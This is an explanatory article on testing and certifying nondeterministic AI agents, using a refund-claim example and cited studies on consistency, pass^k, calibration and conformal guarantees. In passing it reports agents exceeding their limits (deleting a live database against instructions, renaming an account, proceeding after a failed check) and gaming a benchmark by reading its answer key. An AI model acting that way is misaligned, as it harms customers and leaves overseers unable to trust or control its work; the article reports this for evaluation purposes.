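# Verifying the work of nondeterministic AI agents in consequential business processes

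## Why an agent's results vary and what there is to check

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task over several steps by calling software tools, such as a payment system or a database. Companies now give agents work that moves money or affects people's rights, including refund claims, contract review and bookkeeping. Verifying that work means checking whether the agent did it correctly. Engineers usually test conventional software by giving it a known input and comparing the output with the expected one, and they count on getting the same result next time.

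Agents are nondeterministic, which means that identical inputs can lead to different outputs or actions on different runs (a run is one complete attempt by an agent at one task). Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) warn in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* that a test may pass one day and fail the next even though nobody has changed the agent. They add that testers often cannot say what the expected output should be. A reply to a customer can be worded in several acceptable ways, but usually only one refund amount is acceptable.

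### One refund claim

Take a customer who tells an online shop that a kettle arrived broken and asks for her 80 euros back. The agent has four things to do:

- read the claim and pick out the order number, the item and the reason;
- look up the order in the shop's database;
- apply the refund policy to what it has found;
- pay, refuse, or pass the claim to an employee.

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) uses a support agent of this kind to explain how such agents work. At each step, the software around the model combines the instructions, the conversation, the policy, the list of available tools and any results so far into one text. The model writes a continuation, which the software interprets as an action, such as a database lookup. The software carries out the action, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. Everything the model writes later depends on this text,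 so a small difference in how it interprets the claim can lead to a different decision about the money.

### Sampling

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. For each position it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$ and $T$ is the temperature, a setting that spreads the probabilities out or concentrates them. Hydari and Iqbal work through a toy case in which the refund agent has only four possible next steps:

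| Next step | Score | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 2.5 | 86.9% | 63.7% | 45.3% |
| Escalate to a person | 1.35 | 8.7% | 20.2% | 25.5% |
| Ask the customer a question | 1.0 | 4.3% | 14.2% | 21.4% |
| Deny the request | −1.0 | 0.1% | 1.9% | 7.9% |

The software then draws a token at random according to these probabilities. At a temperature of 1, this agent would deny the request about 19 times in 1,000 before looking anything up. The draw comes from a pseudo-random number generator, so an engineer who fixes the generator's starting value can repeat the draws if everything else stays the same.

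Lowering the temperature shifts probability towards the highest-scoring token. At "temperature zero" the software takes the top token every time, which removes the deliberate randomness. The agent's results still vary at this setting, though many people expect them to be repeatable. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports on 60,000 runs, in which coding agents attempted 500 software-repair tasks ten times each in twelve configurations. At temperature zero, one agent solved 19.8% of the tasks on its worst pass and 25.2% on its best. Runs of the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens.

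Setting the temperature to zero can also reduce accuracy. One agent in the study solved 31.4% of tasks at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at zero, although another did equally well at both.

### Server load and rounding

The remaining variation comes partly from rounding. Computers store these numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. For example, adding 0.1 to 10<sup>20</sup> and then subtracting 10<sup>20</sup> gives 0, but subtracting 10<sup>20</sup> from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

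*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in 2025 by the AI laboratory Thinking Machines, attributes changes in the order of a chip's additions to varying batch sizes. A server processes many customers' requests together, and the number of requests in the batch affects how the chip groups its additions. A common theory blamed the many processors on a chip, which finish in an unpredictable sequence. The laboratory repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on such a chip and got the same result down to the last bit, so that theory could not be the main explanation.

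In the laboratory's demonstration, a program multiplied one row of numbers by a matrix, first alone and then as the first of 2,048 rows. The two answers should be mathematically identical, but with entries between −1,000 and 1,000, they differed by as much as 1,669.25. The customer with the broken kettle can't control who else is using the server, yet their requests affect the rounding in the calculations for hers. This usually doesn't change the words, but it can decide which of two nearly tied tokens ranks first.

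Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026), a software vendor's article on the same work, reports that 1,000 identical runs of one prompt produced 80 distinct outputs. With arithmetic routines whose results do not depend on the batch, all 1,000 outputs matched.

Later measurements show that server load can change a model's answers as well as its wording. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, changed only the load on a server and saw the model's answer change on 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems, about 2.5%. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, sent 350 requests to a model one at a time and then again on a busy server. The two versions of each response typically matched for hundreds of tokens, but had almost nothing in common after the first mismatch, because each new token depends on the ones before it.

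Engineers can remove this source of variation by fixing the order of the additions, which is known as deterministic serving. It used to slow servers down a lot. In one test by Gond and colleagues, a single request that needed deterministic serving cut the output of a server handling eleven requests by 56%. Xin and colleagues have since reduced the time per token to 1.04 to 1.17 times normal, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the deterministic modes built into two widely used serving programs. Speed is therefore no longer much of a reason for a company that runs its own model to avoid deterministic serving. A company that rents a model over the internet can use it only if the provider offers it.

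When the same text always produces the same output, an investigator looking into a disputed refusal can replay the model's part of the decision exactly, and a developer can tell whether a changed result came from changed instructions or from the server. The guarantee covers only identical text, so another customer who describes the same fault in a kettle in other words may get a different decision.

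### Data, tools and new versions

An agent's results can also vary because the records and systems it relies on change. Between two runs of the same claim, a colleague may have corrected the order record, the payment system may have timed out, or the return period may have expired overnight. Rerunning the claim then doesn't reproduce the original conditions. Hydari and Iqbal recommend recording the assembled text and every tool result along with the final answer, so that a later replay can use the same text and results.

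Model updates can also change an agent's results. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 20 teams that operate agents. Some kept old models running beside new ones because the newer model broke workflows tuned to the older one's behavior. Test results from the old model are weak evidence about the new one, even if the new one is better on average.

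### Random and systematic error

Even if a company controlled all of this and its agent gave the same answer to the same claim every time, that answer could still be wrong. A random error occurs on some runs of a task and not on others, while a systematic error occurs on every or nearly every run. For example, if the return period for an order in two parcels starts when the second arrives, an agent might always count from the first and so refuse customers who are still in time.

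*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) observes that accuracy cannot distinguish an agent that fails predictably on particular tasks from one that fails at random at the same rate. The paper proposes a separate measure of consistency, $(2p-1)^2$, where $p$ is the share of runs on which the agent succeeds at a task. Anyone buying an agent should know that a task it gets wrong every time scores a perfect 1 on this measure, higher than the 0.96 for a task it gets right 99% of the time.

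A made-up refund department shows what this does to the numbers. It receives 10,000 claims a month. Of these, 100 belong to a type the agent always decides wrongly, like the two-parcel orders. On the other 9,900 the agent errs independently 1% of the time. The expected number of wrong decisions is

$$100 + 0.01 \times 9{,}900 = 199,$$

or just under 2% of the total. The first 100 are there every month. The other 99 are an average, with a standard deviation of about 10, so a month with 185 or 215 wrong decisions would be nothing unusual.

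If the department runs every claim twice, it should expect only about one of the 9,900 to go wrong both times (9,900 × 0.01 × 0.01). All of the 100 will go wrong both times, so the two runs will agree perfectly. Repetition therefore helps find the errors among the 9,900 but reveals almost nothing about those among the 100. If serving were deterministic and the error rate stayed the same, there would still be about 199 wrong decisions, but a rerun would reproduce all of them.

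The example assumes that the department knows which decisions are wrong. In practice, somebody has to supply a reference answer, which is the answer, record or program that the output is checked against, and that reference may itself contain mistakes.

### What a checker can look at

The most obvious thing to check in the kettle claim is the output, meaning whether the agent reached the right decision for the right amount. This check requires a reference answer for that claim, or at least a specification, which is a written statement that defines a correct output or permitted action precisely enough to test.

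A checker can also look at each action before the software carries it out. A payment of 800 euros on an 80-euro order is wrong whether or not the kettle was really broken, and a simple rule can block it. Such checks matter most where nobody can easily undo the damage. Rabanser and colleagues cite the assistant of the software company Replit, which deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. Inspecting that agent's final report would have been too late to prevent the deletion. A rule about permitted payments still won't stop an agent from paying a permitted amount to a customer with no right to it.

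The process is what the agent read, which tools it called and in what order. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner for some information. It renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and waited for 81 turns. The final state shows that the task was unfinished, but only the record of the run shows the renamed account, which nobody restored.

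Wang and colleagues also examined 95 failed runs, using an AI model to label them, so the exact figures warrant some caution. The original fault typically appeared in the first fifth of the run. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence contradicting the mistake before the failure, but in most of those runs no agent acted on it. Retrying from an earlier saved state would often have been useless, because in 56 runs the agent would have followed the same faulty plan or policy again.

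The last thing to check is the batch, which here is the whole month of 10,000 decisions. A manager may need to know whether the error rate is nearer 2% or 10%, and can estimate it from a random sample without having every file read. The estimate does not identify which customers outside the sample received a wrong decision, so a batch that passes can still contain many decisions that need correcting.

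### How companies check agents at present

People do most of the checking. Between July and October 2025, Pan and colleagues surveyed practitioners responsible for 86 agent systems in live use or pilot. Asked how they evaluated their agents, 74% named human checking, 52% named another AI model acting as a judge and 42% named fixed rules. Respondents could choose several methods, and only 31 answered the question, so 74% is about 23 systems. The paper still describes human evaluation as the main method, and every team interviewed that used an AI judge also had people review some of the output. In 68% of the systems that reported how many steps the agent took before a person intervened, the number was at most ten.

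A more recent survey suggests that confidence in purely automated checks is fragile. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports that in July 2026, 75% of companies deploying autonomous agents either let them make some changes to live code or systems based on automated checks alone, or planned to within a year. In August the figure was 56%, with 32% already doing so and 24% working towards it. The share expecting to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

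These were separate groups of volunteers from the readership and survey panel of VentureBeat, a technology news site, with 140 respondents in August, so one month's change is limited evidence. The question was also about software changes, which are quite different from refunds. Still, the respondents had some reason for doubt, since 61% of those whose organisations test before release said that an agent or other AI feature had passed the tests and then failed customers within the previous twelve months.

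Human approval has its own limits, since reviewers miss errors and their time does not grow with the agent's output. *Agentic AI systems are doing more and more work* (Oreskovic, 2026) quotes Gregor Stewart, chief AI officer of the security company SentinelOne, as saying that there is "so much work to audit, that you can't truly be accountable".

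## Running a customer-service agent five times on every task

Bjarnason and colleagues point out that most published scores for AI agents come from running each task once. A single run can't show whether the agent would succeed again. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University therefore ran 15 models five times on each of 191 tasks from two benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a rule for marking the results). The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and were released between March 2024 and May 2026.

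One of the benchmarks, τ-bench, resembles the refund department. Yao and colleagues built it in 2024 to simulate customer service, and the Princeton team used its airline tasks. In each task, the agent receives the airline's rules and tools for reading and changing a booking database. Another AI model plays a customer who wants something, such as an earlier flight. When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with what it should contain. The agent succeeds only if the two match, so it fails if it issues the wrong refund, even if the conversation was polite.

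Cuadron and colleagues (2025) found faults in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, including wrong reference answers and ambiguous instructions, so the Princeton team kept only the other 26. On these, the agents were more accurate than on the full set, and their stated confidence matched their results better. An agent that is rightly sure of its answer looks overconfident when the reference answer is wrong. In December 2025, the operators of *TAU-bench Airline*, an older leaderboard for the same tasks, withdrew the results of one agent setup because its worked examples included tasks from the test.

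The other benchmark, GAIA, consists of questions with short factual answers, which the agent has to find by browsing the web, reading files and running code. The study used only the 165 questions in GAIA's validation set. The Princeton team's online dashboard, *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, reports that some agents looked up the answers in the answer key instead. The key was in a file they could access, and in many cases an agent went straight to a website that hosts a copy. The team blocked access to both before publishing its final results.

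The researchers set the temperature to zero wherever they could. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, don't offer that setting, so the team left them at their providers' defaults. Deliberate random sampling therefore contributes to the variation in results for some models but not others.

### pass@k and pass^k

Two measures summarise repeated runs of a task. pass@k is the probability that at least one of *k* runs succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all *k* succeed. A programmer who can try five versions of a program and keep one that works cares about pass@5. A refund department pays out on the first run, so it needs pass^k, which falls as *k* increases.

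Suppose a tester runs a task *m* times and the agent succeeds *c* times. The usual estimates are

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{m-c}{k}}{\binom{m}{k}}, \qquad \text{pass}^\wedge k = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{m}{k}},$$

where $\binom{m}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose *k* runs out of *m*. The tester then averages the estimates over all tasks.

The pass^k estimate can look odd for a single task. If an agent handles the kettle claim correctly in 8 of 10 runs, the estimate of pass^8 is 1/45, or 2.2%, because only one of the 45 ways to choose eight runs avoids both failures. But an agent with a true success rate of 80% would succeed eight times in a row with probability $0.8^8$, or 17%.

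Both calculations are correct. The 17% assumes that the true success rate is exactly 80%, whereas the tester has seen only ten runs and doesn't know the true rate. If it is 80%, different sets of ten runs would give very different estimates:

| Successes in ten runs | Probability | Estimate of pass^8 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.7% | 100% |
| 9 | 26.8% | 20% |
| 8 | 30.2% | 2.2% |
| 7 or fewer | 32.2% | 0% |

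These estimates average 17% when weighted by their probabilities, so the formula is right on average. An estimate of pass^8 from ten runs of one task is very imprecise, but averaging over many tasks makes it useful.

Skipping the formula and raising the overall success rate to the power *k* is a much bigger mistake. One coding agent that Bjarnason and colleagues tested succeeded in 63.5% of its runs. Raising that rate to the fifth power gives 10%, but the measured pass^5 was 49.1%, because the agent solved many tasks nearly every time and others hardly ever. Its pass@5 was 76.2%. A weaker agent had a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%, so it could solve more than half of the tasks but was reliable on fewer than one in six.

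### Outcome consistency

Rabanser and colleagues wanted a measure of repeatability that did not depend on how good the agent is. Their outcome consistency is the average over all *T* tasks of the consistency formula from the previous section:

$$C = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(2\hat p_t - 1)^2,$$

where $\hat p_t$ is the share of runs of task *t* that succeeded. With five runs, a task scores 1 if all of them have the same result, 0.36 if one differs from the other four, and 0.04 if they split three to two. An earlier version of the paper used a different estimate of the variance, which gave zero to every task with mixed results, even one with four successes out of five. Four readers noticed the mistake independently, and the team corrected it.

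Repairing an agent can lower its outcome consistency, because the formula gives a task the top score of 1 when the agent fails it every time. In the made-up refund department, the 100 claims that the agent always decides wrongly score 1 each, the other 9,900 score 0.9604 each, and the average is 0.9608. If an engineer corrected the agent's reading of the two-parcel rule, so that it decided those 100 claims as reliably as the rest, outcome consistency would fall to 0.9604. The same repair would raise pass^5 from 94.1% to 95.1%.

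The same thing happens with real models. On the dashboard's leaderboard, which averages the two benchmarks, the least accurate of the fifteen agents, at 16.7%, has the fifth-highest outcome consistency. The scores in the first two columns below come from three of the dashboard's pages: *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. The last two columns are calculated from those scores.

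| Model | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Tasks with mixed results | Tasks solved every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | 20.5% | 0.761 | 7 of 26 | 1 to 3 |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 60.3% | 0.795 | 6 of 26 | 12 or 13 |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 79.5% | 0.829 | 5 of 26 | 18 or 19 |

The scores fit three runs of each task exactly and cannot come from five, so the dashboard apparently uses fewer runs here than the paper describes. If so, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 differ in outcome consistency by only one task, which is too little to rank them on consistency, although the difference in the number of tasks they solve every time is substantial.

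Rabanser and colleagues conclude that outcome consistency is low across all models, and that smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones. They suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a task. Smaller models may also be more consistent because they fail consistently, as Claude 3 Haiku's score shows. The team also found that an agent tends to take the same kinds of action on each run but in a different order. An auditor who expects every refund to follow the same sequence of steps would therefore find many exceptions, even among correct refunds.

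### Confidence, rewording and wrong charges

After each task, the researchers asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. They then checked calibration, which is how closely the stated confidence matches the actual success rate. A well-calibrated agent succeeds on 80% of the tasks for which it reports 80% confidence. Recent models were noticeably better calibrated than older ones.

Some of that improvement may come from higher accuracy. An agent that claimed 90% confidence on every airline task would score about 0.70 for calibration if it succeeded as often as GPT-5.2 and 0.90 if it succeeded as often as GPT-5.5. GPT-5.2 actually scored 0.73 and GPT-5.5 scored 0.89.

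A company that wants to pay the safe claims automatically and send the doubtful ones to employees needs an agent that is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. The study pairs every success with every failure and measures the fraction of pairs in which the success had the higher confidence. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance. GPT-5.2 scores 0.57 on the airline tasks and GPT-5.5 scores 0.72. On GAIA, scores did not noticeably improve, and some of the latest models did worse than earlier ones. For most models, keeping only the airline tasks with the highest confidence gave results no better than keeping tasks at random.

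To test the effect of wording, the researchers had a model rewrite each task in five ways, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments but the same content. The better models lost little accuracy on the airline tasks, but several lost a lot on GAIA. The researchers think this is because an airline agent has only a few valid actions to choose from, whereas an agent that misreads a GAIA question can start a completely different search. GPT-5.2's accuracy on the reworded airline tasks was 87% of its accuracy on the originals. GPT-5.5 lost nothing on average, but it may have done better on some reworded tasks and worse on others, so two customers with the same complaint could still get different decisions.

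The team also injected software faults, including timeouts and error messages, into 20% of tool calls, and most models coped almost perfectly. But the test was easier than the 20% rate suggests. According to the paper's pseudocode, the test software retried each failed call up to three times, with success probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%, before the agent saw any fault. The agent therefore had to handle faults on only $0.2 \times 0.7 \times 0.5 \times 0.3 = 2.1\%$ of calls.

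Finally, the researchers had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, read the record of each airline conversation and look for broken rules. This can catch misconduct that leaves no trace in the database, such as changing a booking without checking the customer's identity. The newest models broke far fewer rules than the older ones. Charging or refunding the wrong amount was the most common violation across all models, which matters for anyone who plans to let an agent issue refunds. The exact rates depend on GPT-4o's judgment, which the researchers list as a limitation.

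### Does reliability simply follow capability?

Rabanser and colleagues discuss the objection that reliability doesn't need to be measured because models will become reliable if they keep improving. A model that always succeeds is automatically consistent, and it can correctly state full confidence every time.

The authors accept this for a perfect model but reply that current models are far from perfect, and that researchers keep designing harder tests as models improve. Until models are perfect, two agents with the same accuracy can still differ in how predictably they fail, and a company can give the difficult tasks to people only if it knows which ones the agent will get wrong. Two agents on the leaderboard offer some support, since both are about 50% accurate but one has an outcome consistency of 0.67 and the other 0.55.

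The paper's main conclusion, that two years of rapid progress in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability, is less secure. Its overall reliability score averages consistency, confidence and robustness. A weak agent can earn a high consistency score by failing every time, and most models already scored close to the maximum on handling faults and changed data formats, so the overall score had little room to rise. Claude 3 Haiku solved at most 3 of the 26 airline tasks in all five runs, while GPT-5.5 solved at least 18. By that measure, which is the one that matters to a customer, reliability has improved a great deal along with capability. It is still well short of what a company would want before leaving refunds to an agent, since GPT-5.5 had mixed results on five tasks and never solved two or three.

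### How many runs a verdict needs

Five runs per task are enough to compare models across a whole benchmark, but a company usually wants to know whether its own agent is good enough. In *AgentAssay*, Bhardwaj (2026) proposes a rule with three possible results. The company first chooses a threshold, such as 85% success. It then runs the agent *n* times and computes a 95% confidence interval, a range of success rates compatible with the results. The agent passes if the whole interval is at or above the threshold and fails if the whole interval is below it. Otherwise the test is inconclusive and the company needs more runs.

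With *s* successes in *n* runs and *z* = 1.96, the interval (due to the statistician Edwin Wilson) runs between the two values of

$$\frac{s + z^2/2 \pm z\sqrt{s(n-s)/n + z^2/4}}{n + z^2}.$$

For an agent that succeeds in 90% of its runs, measured against a threshold of 85%, this gives:

| Runs | Successes | 95% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 45 | 78.6% to 95.7% | Inconclusive |
| 100 | 90 | 82.6% to 94.5% | Inconclusive |
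| 200 | 180 | 85.1% to 93.4% | Pass |

Bhardwaj reports slightly different bounds for the same example but reaches the same verdicts. The agent passes with 200 runs, but one more failure would have made the test inconclusive. With 50 runs it would need at least 48 successes to pass, and it would fail with 37 or fewer.

Under this rule, an agent can fail after five runs but cannot pass. An agent that succeeds in only two of the five fails the 85% threshold. One that succeeds in all five has an interval that starts at 57%, and it would need 22 successes in a row to pass. The agent with 8 successes out of 10 has an interval from 49% to 94%, so its true pass^8 could be anywhere from 0.3% to 63%.

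So many runs can be expensive. Bhardwaj estimates that a complex run on a leading model costs 5 to 15 dollars, so testing 50 scenarios 100 times each would cost between 25,000 and 75,000 dollars. A cheaper method, which the statistician Abraham Wald devised, checks the evidence after every run and stops once it is strong enough. The tester can't simply recompute the interval above after each run and stop at the first pass, because every extra look is another chance to pass by luck. Wald's method uses stopping limits that allow for this. To tell a success rate of 90% from one of 80%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 10% risk of missing the decline, it needs about 54 runs on average in either case. A test of fixed size needs about 100. (Bhardwaj gives 52 runs if the rate is still 90% and 34 if it has dropped, but the second figure does not follow from the paper's own formula.)

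A sensible plan is to run a varied set of claims several times each, with extra runs for the types where a mistake would do the most harm. If the company instead ran the kettle claim 200 times, it would learn how dependably the agent handles that claim but nothing about the two-parcel orders. Running 200 different claims once each would give an overall success rate without showing which claims the agent would decide differently next time.

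The same uncertainty affects comparisons between agents. In the coding tests by Bjarnason and colleagues, the gap between an agent's best and worst score on the same 500 tasks ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. A new version that scores 33% may therefore be no better than an old one that scored 31%. *AgentLens* (Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues, 2026) reports low variation between runs on only 16 coding scenarios, so the problem is not equally serious everywhere. However, an average can stay steady while the results of individual tasks change, because gains on some tasks offset losses on others.

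### Newer models that carry on when they should stop

*DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, which are newer than any in the Princeton study. The 97 tasks come from industrial quality control. For example, an agent has to check whether a gauge is precise enough before analysing its measurements, and should stop or take another route if it isn't. Each model attempted every task three times. Across the models, pass@3 ranged from 23% to 37%, and pass^3 from 10% to 29%.

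The researchers also compared decisions at the same point in a task, changing only the data. The models chose correctly 92% of the time when the data allowed the agent to continue, but only 19% of the time when the data required it to stop or change course. In 174 cases, an agent correctly recorded the failed check and then carried out the analysis that the check ruled out. A refund agent making the same error would correctly note that an order's return period had expired and then issue the refund.

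The 19% figure is strict because it counts any forbidden calculation as an error, even if the agent leaves the result out of its report. Human experts who read a sample of the reports estimated that 47% of such decisions relied on invalid evidence, with a margin from 31% to 61%. That rate is still high, and repeated runs would be a poor way to discover it, because most attempts at the 18 tasks that required another route made the same mistake of carrying on. On those tasks, 11 of the 13 models never succeeded in all three runs of any task. Testers can find this kind of error only if they include cases in which the right decision is to refuse.

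Telling the agents that they were allowed to stop had mixed effects. GPT-6 Astra's correct decisions to stop or change course rose from 23% to 79%, but its correct decisions to continue fell from 82% to 67%. In a refund department, that would mean fewer improper payments but more customers wrongly denied refunds. A company that changes its instructions to reduce one kind of error should therefore also rerun the tests for the opposite kind.

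### Unclear instructions as a cause of variation

*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe et al., 2026) investigates why results vary in agents that operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. One such agent, built on GPT-5, solved about 78% of tasks at least once in ten runs but only about 36% in all ten. The researchers changed one possible cause at a time and measured pass^3.

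Removing the randomness from the model's output raised pass^3 for two smaller models, from 12.5% to 18.0% for OpenCUA and from 15.2% to 20.5% for UI-TARS, but lowered it from 22.2% to 16.6% for a third, a Qwen model. Making the agent follow the same written plan on every run restored the Qwen model's original score and did little for the other two. Cosmetic on-screen changes irrelevant to the task lowered a Claude model's pass^3 from 61.2% to 55.7%.

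Clearer instructions helped all three of the stronger models in the study. The researchers rewrote each task to spell out what counted as success, and pass^3 rose from 45.4% to 57.6% for GPT-5, from 61.2% to 67.3% for Claude and from 35.7% to 38.2% for Kimi. They based the new wording on the program that marks the results, so the agents had the exact criteria for passing. Customers can't provide those criteria because they don't know how the company will judge their claims.

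The company does know, because it writes the refund policy. It can state whether the return period for an order in two parcels starts with the first delivery or the second. This may remove a systematic error as well as some of the variation. Claims on which repeated runs disagree are a good place to look for rules that need clarifying, although a rule that the agent always misreads won't show up there.

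## Using agreement between repeated answers as a measure of confidence

Repeated runs can also help a company decide what to do with an individual claim. If ten runs of the kettle claim all end in a refund of 80 euros, the company has more reason to pay than if six end in a refund and four in a refusal. How much more depends on whether the agent's mistakes vary from run to run.

Xuezhi Wang and colleagues introduced the underlying method, self-consistency, in 2022. They had a language model solve the same problem several times, with enough randomness for its reasoning to differ, and took the most frequent final answer. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) reports gains of 17.9 percentage points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 11.0 points on SVAMP, a similar set, without any change to the model.

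### When the most frequent answer is wrong

Voting works when the correct answer is the model's most common one, even if it comes up less than half of the time. Suppose a model answers correctly 40% of the time and gives each of three wrong answers 20% of the time. A single answer will usually be wrong, but with enough samples the correct one will almost certainly win. If the model instead gives the same wrong answer the other 60% of the time, that answer will win, and more samples will only make it look more certain.

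For a simple choice between refund and refusal, with independent runs, the figures are:

| Chance that one run is right | Majority of 5 is right | Majority of 11 is right |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 83.7% | 92.2% |
| 30% | 16.3% | 7.8% |

Arbuzov and colleagues attribute the large gains in mathematics to the kind of mistake involved. Slips in reasoning are usually random, so the other attempts can outvote them, whereas gaps in knowledge cause systematic errors.

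*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) measured how often high agreement goes with a wrong answer. Fifty-three participants in a graduate computing course asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models questions, repeating each one 50 times. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and 48% of those answers were wrong. Answers from the smaller GPT-4.1 mini agreed less often but were slightly more accurate. On 28% of the questions, every participant who ran GPT-4.1 got a wrong answer with high agreement, so chance can't explain those errors.

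Some of the agreement came from the order of the options. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, GPT-4.1's most frequent answer had the same content in every order for only 56% of the questions. A company could run a similar check by changing something that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the documents in a claim. In a small test of newer Claude models, 20% of Sonnet 4.6's high-agreement answers were wrong, as were 36% of those from the larger Opus 4.7. Some of these answers may have been marked wrong because of errors in GPQA's answer key.

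*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that voting among repeated answers lowered accuracy on most of the hard science problems in a test of small models. One model, a version of Llama, was less accurate on the questions where its answers agreed most than on those where they agreed least.

These questions are much harder than a typical refund claim, and an agent that decides 98% of claims correctly would be wrong far less often when its runs agree. Because the same level of agreement can come with very different error rates, a company has to measure the error rate on its own cases.

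### Calibrating on cases with known answers

Mouzouni (2026), in *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration*, turns this measurement into a procedure with a mathematical guarantee. It needs no access to the inside of the model:

1. Collect cases for which somebody has established the acceptable answers. This is the calibration set.
2. Run the system several times on each case (ten in the main experiments) and merge answers that mean the same, such as "80 euros" and "€80.00".
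3. Rank the distinct answers from most to least frequent, breaking ties at random, and add "none of these" at the end of the list.
4. Record the position of the first acceptable answer. If no run produced one, record the position of "none of these".
5. Use the recorded positions to choose how many entries to keep for new cases.

The last step is conformal calibration. With *n* labelled cases and a tolerated miss rate of *α*, the number of entries to keep is the *k*-th smallest recorded position, where

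$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

and the brackets mean rounding up. Suppose the refund department has labelled 99 past claims and tolerates a miss rate of 10%, so that *k* is 90. Its records might look like this:

| Position of the first acceptable entry | Claims | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84 | 84 |
| 2 | 11 | 95 |
| 3 | 4 | 99 |

The 90th smallest position is 2, so the department keeps two entries for each new claim. If seven runs of the kettle claim give a refund of 80 euros and three give 65 euros, an employee can choose between those two amounts. If all ten runs give 80 euros, the list is "80 euros" and "none of these".

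Mouzouni also defines a reliability level, the number of cases whose most frequent answer is acceptable divided by *n* + 1. Here it is 84/100, or 84%. A department that tolerated a miss rate of 16% could therefore keep only the most frequent answer. With only 99 claims, the reliability level is a rough estimate of how often that answer is acceptable. The 95% lower confidence bound is about 78%.

### What the guarantee covers

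The guarantee comes from sorting a new claim together with the 99 labelled ones by position. If the new claim comes from the same mix of cases, it is equally likely to land anywhere in the order, so it has a 90% chance of being among the first 90 of the 100. Ties can only raise that chance. The list for the new claim therefore has at least a 90% chance of either containing an acceptable answer or including the "none of these" warning when no run has found one.

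This guarantee holds for any system, however bad, because a weak one produces longer lists or more warnings. But the 90% is an average over all cases like those in the calibration set, not the probability that a given claim is right, and the guarantee need not hold for any particular group of claims. Two-parcel orders are 1% of the fictional department's claims, so the agent could get every one of them wrong without breaking the guarantee. It may not hold for unanimous claims either, so a company that wants to pay those automatically must check their error rate separately.

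The guarantee no longer holds if the mix of cases changes. If two-parcel orders become more common before Christmas, or customers learn which stories the agent accepts, the new claims no longer resemble the labelled ones. Mouzouni discusses giving more weight to the labelled cases that resemble the new ones, but this requires knowing how the mix has changed. After a model update, the company has to rerun the calibration, but it can reuse the labels.

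A small calibration set limits how low a miss rate can be guaranteed. With 99 labelled claims, no finite list can guarantee a rate below 1%. A small set may also be unrepresentative by chance. The 90% is an average over all the sets the department might have drawn, so the figure for the set it has could be below 90%. At 95% confidence, a standard bound limits the shortfall to 27 percentage points with 20 labels, 12 with 99 and 8 with 250. All of this assumes that the labels are right, and even published reference answers are sometimes wrong.

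### Results on single questions

Mouzouni tested five models from the first half of 2025, each on up to five benchmarks. The table gives reliability levels for the two benchmarks run on all five models, with 95% lower bounds in brackets. MMLU is a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 academic subjects.

| Model | MMLU (general knowledge) | GSM8K (school mathematics) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 83.4% (80.6%) | 94.6% (92.9%) |
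| GPT-4.1 mini | 81.6% (78.7%) | 96.0% (94.5%) |
| Mistral Small | 77.8% (74.7%) | 93.8% (91.9%) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66.7% (63.2%) | 95.4% (93.8%) |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 66.5% (63.0%) | 89.8% (87.5%) |

Llama 4 Maverick does better than GPT-4.1 in mathematics and far worse in general knowledge, so a certificate for one kind of work does not show how reliable a model is at another. The highest level in the study, 96.8% for GPT-4.1 on the question set TruthfulQA, is less trustworthy than the rest because GPT-4.1 itself judged which of its answers were acceptable, without seeing any reference answers. In the tests where Mouzouni could check GPT-4.1's verdicts, it approved between 38% and 94% of the wrong answers.

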